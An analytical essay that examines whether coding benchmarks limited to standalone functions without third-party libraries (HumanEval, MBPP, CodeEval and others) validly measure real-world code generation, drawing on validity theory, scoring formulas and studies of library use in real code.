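# Do coding benchmarks that exclude third-party libraries measure real-world code generation?

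## What do standalone-function benchmarks test, and what would make their scores valid?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way to mark the answers. Researchers and companies use them to compare language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next. In one common design, each problem requires a single short function that needs only the programming language and its standard library, the modules that ship with the language. This is called a standalone function. Python's standard library includes `os`, for working with files and folders, and `datetime`, for dates.

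Much practical code also calls third-party libraries, which other people publish and programmers install separately. Examples include NumPy for fast arithmetic on arrays of numbers, Django for running websites and TensorFlow for training neural networks. Programmers use a library through its API, meaning its functions, classes and parameters. Benchmarks of standalone functions exclude these libraries, and researchers disagree about how much their scores reveal about practical programming. That depends on how the scores are produced and what conclusions people want to draw from them.

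### From prompt to score

Two benchmarks from 2021 set the pattern for standalone-function tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval, and *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). The design spread. By 2024, a public leaderboard listed HumanEval scores for more than 120 code models, and a later benchmark, MXEVAL, included problems from both sets translated into other programming languages.

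A HumanEval prompt consists of a function's signature (its name and parameters) and a docstring, the plain-English description that Python programmers write under the signature. The docstring usually includes an example or two of input and output. An invented prompt in the same style:

```python
def spread(xs: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the sample standard deviation of the numbers in xs.
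    >>> round(spread([2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]), 3)
    2.138
    """
```

The model writes the body of the function. Chen and colleagues cut the output off as soon as the model started on something new, such as another function or a class. Their software then ran the finished function in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty or malicious code from reaching the rest of the machine or the network. The software tested the function by calling it on a series of inputs with known answers. The model does not see these tests, and the function must pass all of them to count as correct. A function that passes seven out of eight counts as wrong, as does one that crashes.

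Scoring code by running tests replaced the older practice of comparing the model's text with a reference solution. Text comparison works poorly because a correct function can be written in many ways. Chen and colleagues checked this with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They also pointed out that developers judge code by whether it passes tests.

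HumanEval has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its developers wrote all of them by hand because Codex, the model they were testing, had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many existing problem sets. The problems cover language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and some resemble easy job-interview questions. Their difficulty varies a lot. Codex succeeded on 90% of its attempts to add one to every number in a list, and on 17% of its attempts to sum the odd numbers in even positions. A third problem supplies a function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three, and the task is to write the function that unscrambles it. Codex succeeded on about 0.5% of its attempts at this problem, which requires no library, only a careful reading of the ten lines of Python supplied.

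Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote MBPP's 974 problems, each with a short description, a self-contained solution and three tests. Austin and colleagues tagged 100 randomly chosen problems and found that 58% were mathematical, 43% involved lists and 19% involved strings (a problem could have more than one tag). The median solution is five lines long.

Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes its three tests in the prompt. A model could therefore pass by writing a function that only returns the three expected answers. Austin and colleagues checked for this and found that solutions mostly passed further tests that the model had not seen. Hidden tests make hard-coding the answers much more difficult, though seven or eight of them can still miss a mistake on an unusual input.

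### Counting correct answers

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct function on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The standard score, pass@k, allows for this. It is the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n answers per problem, counted the c that were correct, and computed

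pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every possible handful of k answers out of the n, and the numerator counts the handfuls that contain only wrong ones. Their ratio is therefore the chance of drawing nothing but failures.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to one problem and three are correct. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five answers contain no correct answer, so the score is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 1, the formula reduces to the share of correct answers, 0.3. If the benchmark had two more problems, one that the model always solved and one that it never solved, the model's overall pass@1 would be 43% and its pass@5 would be 64%.

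A shortcut is to compute 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ from the observed success rate of 0.3, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is biased. It is too low on average because a success rate from ten answers is uncertain, and the fifth power keeps errors above and below the true rate from cancelling.

The choice of k matters far more than the choice of estimator. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues defended the larger number as a rough stand-in for how people program, by trying things and fixing them. But they also noted that pass@k measures what someone could achieve by picking the best of k answers with advance knowledge of the tests. A developer who accepts suggestions from an autocomplete tool has no such tests, so pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with its first answer, is closer to that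 developer's position. Even pass@1 depends on the sampling settings. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so published scores are comparable only if the models were run with similar settings.

### What a function depends on

The usual definition of a standalone function comes from *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of functions from real Python and Java projects. *CoderEval* sorts functions into six levels by what each one needs from outside its own body, which is more precise than asking only whether a function uses libraries.

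| Level | What the function needs | Python example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contained | Built-in features, with no import | `min()`, `print()` |
| Standard library | Modules that ship with the language | `os`, `sys` |
| Public library | Published packages that need installing | `requests` |
| Class | Other code in the same class | a method called through `self` |
| File | Code elsewhere in the same file | a helper function |
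| Project | Code in the project's other files | a shared utilities module |

A function belongs to the furthest level it depends on, though it may also use things from earlier levels. Standalone functions are those at the first two levels, before a programmer has to install anything.

The label "non-standalone" covers two different demands, knowing a public library and navigating a particular project's own code. A file-level function may call both NumPy and a helper function, or it may call no library at all. Yu and colleagues found that models did worse on non-standalone functions, but that result alone cannot show which demand was responsible. It helps to separate library tasks, whose expected solution calls a third-party library, from repository tasks, which a model solves inside an existing project using that project's code.

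In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) applied the six levels to nine benchmarks. They placed HumanEval at the standard-library level and MBPP at the self-contained level, and found that built-in features could solve most of the problems in six of the nine. A single label for a whole benchmark is a bit rough, because Austin and colleagues describe some MBPP problems as needing basic standard-library functions, but neither HumanEval nor MBPP requires an installed package.

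The invented `spread` problem shows what changes at the boundary. Here are three correct solutions, one for each of the first three levels:

```python
# Built-in features only
def spread(xs):
    mean = sum(xs) / len(xs)
    return (sum((x - mean) ** 2 for x in xs) / (len(xs) - 1)) ** 0.5

# Standard library
import statistics
def spread(xs):
    return statistics.stdev(xs)

# Third-party library
import numpy as np
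def spread(xs):
    return np.std(xs, ddof=1)
```

Writing the plain version requires knowing the formula, including that a sample standard deviation divides by one less than the number of values, and expressing it correctly in Python. The standard-library version instead requires knowing that the `statistics` module exists and that its `stdev` function is for samples, while `pstdev` is for whole populations.

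The NumPy version is just as short but easy to get wrong. By default, `np.std` divides by the full number of values, so without `ddof=1` it returns 2.0 for the list in the prompt instead of the correct 2.138. The code runs and the number looks plausible, and knowing the rules of Python isn't enough to catch the mistake. A programmer has to remember the default, look it up, or run the code and notice the mismatch. A model that gives a single answer without running anything can only remember it. The versions also handle a one-number list differently. The plain and standard-library functions stop with an error, while the NumPy version issues a warning and returns "not a number", which can then spread unnoticed through the rest of a program.

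The tests check only what the function returns, so they would accept any of the three solutions if NumPy were installed. A model can therefore solve this problem, and a whole benchmark of similar ones, without showing whether it knows NumPy. Excluding third-party libraries also doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from memory, since telling the standard library's `stdev` from `pstdev` also requires recall.

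### Three kinds of evidence

Whether the missing NumPy knowledge is a defect depends on what the score is used for. Psychologists and educational testers have studied this kind of question for decades under the name of validity, which is roughly how well evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. AI benchmark researchers have adopted their vocabulary, and three of its terms are useful for coding tests.

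*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes content validity as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what the test claims to measure. One can examine this without running a model, by comparing the problems with the activity they stand for. HumanEval covers short algorithmic exercises reasonably well, but it has obvious gaps as a sample of what Python programmers do at work, and library use is one of them. Such gaps are common. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

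Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, measured it across 56 benchmarks by ranking 53 models on each and correlating the rankings. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. It depends only on the order, so two benchmarks can correlate perfectly even if scores are around 90% on one and 30% on the other.

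Agreement between two benchmarks is limited evidence that either is valid. Desai and colleagues point out that hardly any benchmark has been properly validated, so two tests may agree even though both are bad. Disagreement is ambiguous too, since both tests may be sound but define the ability differently. Agreement should also be selective, a requirement called discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should converge, with part of that convergence specific to mathematics. Desai and colleagues found little discriminant validity among tests of capability. Rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability. If a standalone test and a library test rank models alike, the reason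 may be only that some models are better at nearly everything.

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI coding agents, describes predictive validity as whether measurements predict outcomes that theory connects with the ability. For a coding test, the outcome might be how much work developers complete with a model's help, or how long they take, and somebody has to measure it separately from the score. A test can predict such outcomes well without covering every relevant skill if the skills it leaves out rise and fall with the ones it includes. Even a test with realistic problems can predict them poorly, for instance because its marking is unreliable.

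### How a score misleads, and for whom

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the measurement theorist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail, both of which he thought affected every test. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and misses part of the ability. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability.

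Leaving out libraries may be an example of the first failure. The second takes two forms, irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness, and standalone benchmarks have shown signs of both. Some MBPP problems had ambiguous descriptions or odd function signatures. Austin and colleagues repaired a subset by hand, and on a hundred problems that appeared in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%. Since the model's programming ability had not changed, part of its earlier failure came from how crowdworkers had written the problems.

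Messick's example of irrelevant easiness is a reading test whose passage some of the readers already know. Similarly, a language model may have seen a benchmark's solutions in training. Siddiq and colleagues searched the output of five models for near-copies of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Given the original prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reproduced 4 solutions exactly, ignoring layout and comments, or 11 counting those with renamed variables. StarCoder, whose training data they had checked for HumanEval and found clean, produced no exact copies on the same prompts and at most one with renamed variables. They concluded that GPT-3.5 had probably seen the benchmark. That seems likely, although a few matches can be coincidence when functions are this short. Even StarCoder produced up to two exact copies, or four counting renamed variables, after the team corrected the wording and formatting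 of the prompts.

Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the scores are meant to show. Messick discusses a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading. If the scores are meant to show only what people know about the subject, the reading contaminates them, because poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. But the reading belongs in the test if the scores are meant to predict performance in a job that requires both the knowledge and the reading. He concluded that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on scores, rather than of the test itself.

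Whether a forgotten `ddof=1` should count against a model also depends on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that the model understands Python's foundational semantics, a failure on NumPy's default is noise, and the test is better without it. Those semantics are what the language's own constructs do when they run, such as which variables a function can see, what happens when code changes a list while looping over it, and how errors propagate. But if a laboratory wants a model to write its data analysis, it needs to know about the NumPy failure, and a benchmark that never uses NumPy is too narrow even if its measurements are free of noise.

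Whether HumanEval is valid depends on how its scores are used, and evidence for one use doesn't automatically support another. A researcher who wants to know which of two models is better at practical coding needs the ranking to stay the same on tasks that use libraries, but can accept scores that are too high for both models. A company that wants to estimate how often generated Django code will work also needs the scores to be close to the actual success rate. A manager who wants to forecast how much time developers will save needs a measured link between scores and working hours, which can't be established by inspecting the problems.

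## Why are third-party libraries left out, and does the case for doing so hold?

Benchmarks leave out third-party libraries partly for convenience. A problem that needs only Python runs on any machine with a suitable version of Python, but one that uses NumPy also needs a version of NumPy that works with the reference solution and the tests. Larger projects need many such packages at once.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much work it can take to include third-party libraries. The benchmark has 2,294 repository tasks made from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the SWE-bench team builds a Docker image, a packaged software environment with the project installed as it was before the human developers' fix. Some tasks still break, typically because tests need the internet or projects clash with their listed dependencies.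 The research organisation Epoch AI dropped 16 such tasks from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software engineers had checked, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI expects the effect on scores to be negligible, but notes that GPT-5's published score covered 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489, so the two scores come from slightly different sets of tasks.

Libraries also change between releases, so a model can fail because it learned a different version from the one on the test machine. Its score then depends partly on when its developers collected their training data.

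Standalone problems are also easier to translate into other programming languages, since a task like adding up a list of numbers makes sense in almost any of them. MultiPL-E translated HumanEval and MBPP into 18 more languages, and the AI company Cohere ported HumanEval to COBOL, an old business language. In Cohere's report *Command A* (2025), the model of that name scores 25.3% in COBOL and 76.2% across six more common languages, including Python and Java. Since the problems are the same, most of that difference probably comes from the model's proficiency in COBOL. Problems written around NumPy would not allow this comparison, because NumPy is a Python library.

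These are good reasons to build a standalone test, but they are mostly about saving effort. A container with fixed versions removes much of the trouble, and a set of short NumPy problems could share one container. The convenience of a standalone test also doesn't affect whether we can infer anything from its scores about code that uses NumPy.

### When a library does the work

A better argument is that a library call can hide what a model does not know. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARBench*, built a benchmark of 300 machine-learning tasks around this idea. In one of them, the model has to fit a linear regression, which means finding the weights that bring a linear formula as close as possible to some data. The library scikit-learn has a ready-made `LinearRegression` that does this in a few lines. ARBench forbids it and requires the normal equation:

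θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, with one row per data point, y holds the outputs, and θ holds the weights. In the task's example, the rows of X are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), and y is (1, 2, 3). XᵀX then has the rows (3, 6) and (6, 14), Xᵀy is (6, 14), and the equation gives θ = (0, 1), the line on which output equals input. A model that calls `LinearRegression` gets the same answer without showing that it can code this calculation itself.

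The evaluation software enforces the ban by replacing forbidden import statements with the ones the task allows, so an answer that relies on scikit-learn fails. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 66.3% of the tasks. The benchmark has two halves, one drawn from programming websites and the other generated by a language model, and none of the 20 models on the leaderboard solved more than 30% of the hard tasks in either half.

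Liu and colleagues conclude that models excel when they can use high-level APIs and struggle when they can't. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they report no run of the same tasks with scikit-learn allowed. The hard tasks may be hard even with the library. In the generated half, the average reference solution is 62 lines long, compared with 7 for HumanEval.

The case for the ban still seems right to me for the narrow purpose of testing whether a model can write an algorithm, since such a test should forbid calls that supply the algorithm.

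That purpose doesn't require a ban on all third-party libraries. ARBench itself allows NumPy, and its reference solution for the regression task calls `np.linalg.inv` to invert the matrix, which is also an algorithm. Similarly, the standard library's `statistics.stdev` implements a formula so that the caller doesn't have to write it. Which calls a benchmark should forbid depends on the skill it tests, and whether a call is in the standard library is a poor guide to that.

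### CodeEval and its defence

Brahman and Mahoor (2025), in *CodeEval*, go further and argue that a test without third-party libraries loses no real-world relevance. (Their benchmark is unrelated to Yu and colleagues' *CoderEval*, which includes functions that use libraries.)

CodeEval has 602 handwritten Python problems in 24 categories, which range from basic data types to inheritance and concurrency (running several tasks at once). Of these, 374 require a function and 228 require a class, a template for objects that combine data with the functions that work on it. Brahman and Mahoor labelled each problem beginner, intermediate or advanced.

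In one intermediate problem, the model must write a generator, a function that produces values one at a time, for the running total of a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, it should output 1, 3, 6, 10, 15. One of the three tests uses an empty list and checks that the generator stops immediately. Unlike HumanEval, CodeEval gives partial credit, so a generator that fails only this test earns two-thirds of a point.

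Brahman and Mahoor tested 15 models, whose scores ran from 21.1% to 90.5%. Six of them show the pattern (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Overall | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Functions | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.5 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 91.4 | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 84.7 | 93.8 | 88.1 | 74.2 | 88.6 | 78.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.0 | 89.1 | 83.1 | 69.9 | 82.7 | 75.6 |
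| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 89.9 | 77.5 | 58.9 | 79.3 | 65.2 |
| Command R | 54.5 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 65.9 |
| Command R+ | 21.1 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 20.3 | 3.3 | 50.2 |

They acknowledge that CodeEval does not cover frameworks such as NumPy, Django and TensorFlow, but write that "we do not believe this limits real-world relevance". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Foundational semantics is the bedrock of reliable software, and many developers and researchers care how well models understand it.
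2. CodeEval captures this understanding, as the wide range of scores and the gap between difficulty levels demonstrate.
3. Leaving out third-party libraries therefore does not limit the benchmark's real-world relevance.

The claim about bedrock is hard to dispute. A Django website is also a Python program, and a model that misunderstands loops or exceptions will write bad Django code. So practical work requires knowing the language, but the forgotten `ddof=1` shows that knowing the language isn't enough. Brahman and Mahoor's conclusion follows only if models that are good at the language are also good enough at libraries. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and they offer no evidence for it.

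### Where the spread comes from

A wide range of scores shows that a test separates models, but not which ability separates them. A quiz on NumPy's default settings would probably produce a wide range too. Most of CodeEval's range also seems to come from a fault in how two models' answers were produced or read.

Command R+, an older Cohere model, scored 3.3% on functions and 50.2% on classes, although most models scored lower on classes. It beat o4-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on operator overloading (making symbols such as `+` work on new kinds of object), with a score of 69.1%. But it scored zero on sorting and slicing, even though 13 of the other 14 models scored at least 96% and a model that can define addition for a new class can almost certainly sort a list.

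The explanation may be that some answers contain no code at all, which the appendix on errors lists as a separate error type. The figures for the different types add up to about 16.6 for every model, even though overall error rates range from 6.0% to 76.1%, so they are probably shares scaled to a common total. If so, missing code accounts for about 95% of Command R+'s errors and 76% of the smaller Command R's. Among the other 13 models, only o4-mini has any such errors, at about 2%.

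Brahman and Mahoor attribute the missing code to failed or truncated generation. The results would look the same if the software that extracts the code couldn't handle the format of the answers. Neither problem would reveal much about Python semantics. Cohere's own tests also make it unlikely that Command R+ can't write functions. *Command A* reports a score of 78.8% on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, for what appears to be the same release of the model.

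Without Command R+ and Command R, the range of scores shrinks from 69.4 points to 16.5 (74.0% to 90.5%). Some of the remaining spread probably does reflect programming ability, because the lowest-scoring model left, Qwen3-4B, is small and does worst on the advanced problems.

### What the difficulty levels establish

The other piece of evidence is Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

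d = (average on easier problems − average on harder problems) / standard deviation

Brahman and Mahoor cite a d of 0.790 between the beginner and advanced levels, which is close to a large effect by the usual convention. Nearly all of that difference comes between intermediate and advanced, where d is 0.722. Between beginner and intermediate, d is only 0.150. The p-value for that gap is 0.067, meaning that if the two levels were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 7% of the time, which is above the customary 5% threshold. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini did slightly better on the intermediate problems than on the beginner ones.

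The faulty runs from the two Command models make the difficulty levels look less distinct than they are. Across all 15 models, the average scores are 85.0% for beginner problems, 82.1% for intermediate and 69.5% for advanced. Without the Command models, they are 92.6%, 88.0% and 75.3%, which widens the gap between beginner and intermediate from about 3 points to 4.6. The difficulty labels therefore seem reasonable, though the gaps between levels are uneven.

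But reasonable difficulty labels show only that problems labeled harder are also harder for models. They don't show that the difficulty comes from semantics, and they have even less to do with excluding libraries. ARBench allows NumPy, yet scores at its difficulty levels are much further apart. In the half drawn from programming websites, o4-mini's score falls from 80.3% on easy tasks to 29.4% on hard ones.

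### Small gaps and large ones

If CodeEval captured most of what matters in practical programming, its scores should usually reflect a large practical difference between two models. GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Opus 4 are a useful pair to compare because they were released about two years apart. They score 80.0% and 84.7%, with 95% margins of error of 3.0 and 2.7 points. These intervals overlap, but Claude Opus 4 is probably still better on CodeEval, though not by much. If the two scores are independent, the margin of error on their difference is √(3.0² + 2.7²), or about 4 points, so the true gap is probably between 0.7 and 8.7 points.

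The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4 looks very large on repository tasks. Jimenez and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17% of SWE-bench's issues when a search tool chose which files it saw, and 1.09% when it was given the right files, trimmed to the relevant lines. For Claude Opus 4, the closest evidence comes from mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands and see the results. According to the SWE-bench team's news page, mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. In August, the SWE-bench team (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 was still unbeaten in this setup, which suggests a score of about 65% or higher.

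These figures are not directly comparable. GPT-3.5 had one attempt and could not run anything, while Claude Opus 4 could explore the project and test its changes. The tasks in the Verified subset are also cleaner. Some of the difference therefore comes from the setup, but the published numbers are not enough to work out how much.

Cohere's report allows a fairer comparison, since the company ran several models itself with identical prompts:

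| Model | MBPP+ (standalone functions) | SWE-bench Verified (repository tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command R7B | 72.0% | 3.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.8% | 17.0% |
| Command A | 86.2% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 45.8% |

From the top to the bottom of this table, the standalone score rises by a quarter and the repository score rises almost thirteenfold, so a few points on an easy test can correspond to a large difference on a hard one.

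Missing libraries don't explain all of this, because repository tasks also require a model to find the relevant code in a large project and change it without breaking anything else. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 231 Django tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, but in those tasks the model repairs Django's own source code rather than using Django to build a website. The original SWE-bench study contains one hint about libraries. Jimenez and colleagues read 11 answers from early models closely and found that the models tended to write basic Python and ignore both third-party libraries and the project's existing code, which a standalone test would not penalise.

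A standalone test can also be made harder without adding libraries. On ARBench's generated tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 26.7% and o4-mini 65.1%, a gap of 38 points, compared with 8 points on CodeEval. CodeEval's gaps are therefore small in large part because its problems are easy, and perhaps also because it gives partial credit to answers that miss an edge case. Models also approach the maximum score on repository benchmarks. By September 2026, the best model had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard.

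### The libraries that stayed in

CodeEval leaves out third-party libraries but includes the standard library. Six of its categories cover dates, file paths, logging, random numbers, file formats and web requests. Together they contain 132 problems, or 22% of the benchmark. Solving them requires knowledge of the functions and parameters of particular modules as well as the rules of Python.

Brahman and Mahoor report that scores on the date, file-path and logging modules range from 13% to 99%. The 13% is from Command R, one of the two faulty runs, but the other 13 models still range from 57% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick have almost identical overall scores, 86.8% and 86.5%, yet they score 70.5% and 89.4% on logging. There are only 21 logging problems, so that gap could be chance. Brahman and Mahoor suggest that familiarity with specific APIs differs between models and may depend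 on their training data.

The claim that leaving out third-party libraries isolates foundational semantics is weaker if a model can lose points for forgetting how to configure Python's `logging` module. It is hard to see why forgetting `ddof=1` in NumPy should be a different kind of mistake. The best reason for treating them differently is practical, since `logging` comes with Python and NumPy has to be installed.

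Once the faulty runs are set aside, CodeEval still gives a repeatable measure of how well models write short, self-contained Python, including code that uses parts of the standard library. Its categories can also suggest where to look for weaknesses. For example, no model scored above 78% on concurrency, although that category has only 22 problems. Excluding third-party libraries makes sense for this purpose because it keeps the environment simple and removes one source of unrelated failures. CodeEval's data cannot show whether the scores also hold for code that uses NumPy or Django, since none of its problems use them.

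## How much real code depends on third-party libraries?

Two counts of functions in open-source projects each found that more than 70% are not standalone, but neither measured how many call a third-party library. It therefore remains possible that practical code rarely calls such libraries. If so, a benchmark could leave them out and miss very little.

### Two counts, two definitions

Yu and colleagues made the first count while building *CoderEval*. They found that over 70% of the functions in the 100 most popular Python and 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub were non-standalone. Their software distinguished a project's own code from everything else using lists of each language's built-in features, its standard library, and the packages on PyPI and Maven Central, the main public collections for Python and Java.

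The 70% therefore mixes library calls with calls to the project's own code. Even a breakdown by dependency level would not fully separate them, because a function that uses both NumPy and its own class is counted only as "class".

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made the second count in *DevEval*, another benchmark of functions from real Python projects. They chose the ten most popular topics on PyPI and took the 50 projects with the most GitHub stars in each. Of more than a million functions in these 500 projects, 73.8% were non-standalone, with an average of 3.22 dependencies each.

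This count defines "standalone" differently from the first, so it doesn't confirm it. Li and colleagues allow a standalone function to use public libraries as well as built-in features, and they classify PandasEval and NumpyEval, benchmarks for the data libraries pandas and NumPy, as 100% standalone. They count as dependencies only things that the project itself defines. About 44% of these dependencies are on the function's own class, and the rest are split almost evenly between the same file and other files. The NumPy version of `spread` is therefore standalone under Li and colleagues' definition but not under Yu and colleagues'.

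Li and colleagues illustrate a non-standalone function with `namespace`, from an email package called IMAPClient. It uses a method and a setting from its own class, another class in the same file and two functions from other files, but it calls no third-party library. To write it, a model needs access to the rest of the project, and information about popular packages would not help.

The share of *CoderEval*'s 230 Python problems that count as non-standalone depends on the definition. The pass rates that Yu and colleagues report for each level imply that 63 problems need only Python and its standard library, 21 also need a public library, and 146 use the project's own code. Yu and colleagues count the last two groups as non-standalone, which makes 167 problems (73%). Li and colleagues count only 146 (64%) because they treat the 21 library problems as standalone. Anywhere from 21 to 167 problems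 could call a third-party library, since those that use the project's own code may call libraries too.

The range is even wider for the 500 projects in *DevEval*. Any function there might call a library, whether or not it uses the project's own code, so the 73.8% figure gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for library use.

The choice of projects also affects what counts as a library call. People publish Python libraries on PyPI, so many of these functions are probably parts of libraries. A call to a NumPy function counts as a third-party call in an analyst's script but not inside NumPy itself. Popular published packages are unlikely to be typical of company code or of short scripts for a single analysis. The million functions also appear to include many trivial ones. Before looking for benchmark problems, Li and colleagues discarded empty functions and initialisers, which set up new objects,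 leaving 590,365 functions.

### Counting imports

Import statements, the lines that load a library into a file, are more direct evidence. *Gistable* (2018) examined 30 randomly chosen Python gists, snippets that programmers share on GitHub, and found that 16 relied on a third-party package. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The share of functions that need a third-party package is probably lower, because the gists in the full collection averaged 92 lines and only one function in a file may use the package.

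Third-party libraries can look more or less common depending on how import statements are counted. *An Empirical Analysis of the Python Package Index (PyPI)* (2019) found that packages on PyPI imported Django more often than any other package or standard library module. But when submodules such as `django.db` were counted separately, the seven most common imports all came from the standard library, as did 12 of the top 20. Some of the Django imports also came from automatically generated boilerplate.

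More recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks in several steps. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that five agents had written for projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The table shows how many pull requests added at least one import of each kind.

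| Language | Pull requests | Standard library | Third-party library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 11.1% | 38.1% |
| Python | 7,190 | 33.1% | 26.6% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.3% | 3.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| All | 26,760 | 19.4% | 21.8% |

Go makes up more than a third of the sample and greatly lowers the overall figure. Among pull requests in the other languages, 33% added a third-party import. Twist and Zhang suggest that Go's strong standard library and its programmers' reluctance to add dependencies may explain the difference. A test without third-party libraries would therefore leave out much less of the work in Go than in TypeScript.

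These percentages understate library use because they include only newly added import lines. An agent editing a file that already imports NumPy can add NumPy calls without affecting the count. Agents also seem to work mostly with libraries that a project already has, since only 1.3% of the pull requests added anything to the project's dependency list.

The Python figure also covers different kinds of work. The most common third-party import was pytest, a tool for running tests, which appeared in 812 pull requests, compared with 125 for NumPy and 60 for pandas. Writing tests with pytest is ordinary programming work, but a benchmark of data-analysis problems would not cover it.

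A benchmark probably doesn't need thousands of packages to cover much of everyday library use. *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) counted 2.47 million Python imports in posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of the 4,366 libraries imported, the top 0.4%, or about 17, accounted for half of all imports. *An Empirical Study of Usages, Updates and Risks of Third-Party Libraries* (2020) also found that Java projects called only a very small part of most libraries' APIs. There are still many less common packages, though, and the agents in Twist and Zhang's sample imported 3,988 different packages.

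### What people ask models to write

The code people ask a model to write may differ from the code that already exists. For example, a developer might ask for a short text-processing function and write the code that connects it to Django by hand. For someone choosing a coding assistant, developers' requests matter more than the code on GitHub.

ODEX, an early attempt to test a broader range of requests, is a benchmark that does not restrict problems to a fixed set of libraries. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) lists how often each library occurs in it. "None", meaning no import, makes up 41.9% of the entries, pandas 7.7% and NumPy 7.6%, followed by the standard library's `re` and `os` modules. A problem that uses two libraries has two entries, so the share of problems with no import is somewhat higher than 41.9%. These figures describe only one benchmark,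 and they depend on its designers' choices as well as on demand.

Xiao Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *RealisticCodeBench* from code that developers had obtained from a model. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and collected over 2,100 samples in five programming languages. They removed code that was very short, repetitive or hard to test, which left 376 samples, 172 of them in Python. They then rewrote the problems so that models could not simply recall the originals, and asked 13 engineers whether developers would realistically use a model for each one.

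The benchmark classifies problems by subject and input type, not by library, but its translations roughly indicate library use. Yu, Chen and colleagues translated the problems between languages where they could. For example, a problem about the memory size of a PyTorch tensor or NumPy array stayed in Python because the other languages have no direct equivalent. Since 346 of the 376 problems have a JavaScript version, at most 30, or 8%, can depend on something that exists only in Python.

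The share that uses some library could be much higher than 8%. Reading a spreadsheet or drawing a chart often involves a library, and JavaScript has libraries for both. On the other hand, code may import a library that the problem doesn't require. One published example, a function that computes the digits of π, imports NumPy and pandas, although its method needs neither.

Another example began as code that prepared database queries for asyncpg, a third-party Python library. The benchmark problem requires only converting the query text from one format to another, and the published solution does this with Python's standard `re` module. So developers who regularly use third-party libraries may still ask models for functions that don't call any.

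The selection probably makes library use look rarer than it is. Yu, Chen and colleagues excluded code that depended on external data or on communication between a website's pages and its server, because it was hard to test. That rule would remove a lot of ordinary Django code. The search also missed generated code that developers didn't label. The benchmark is based on the premise that developers mostly give models manageable tasks, which is less true now that agents write whole pull requests.

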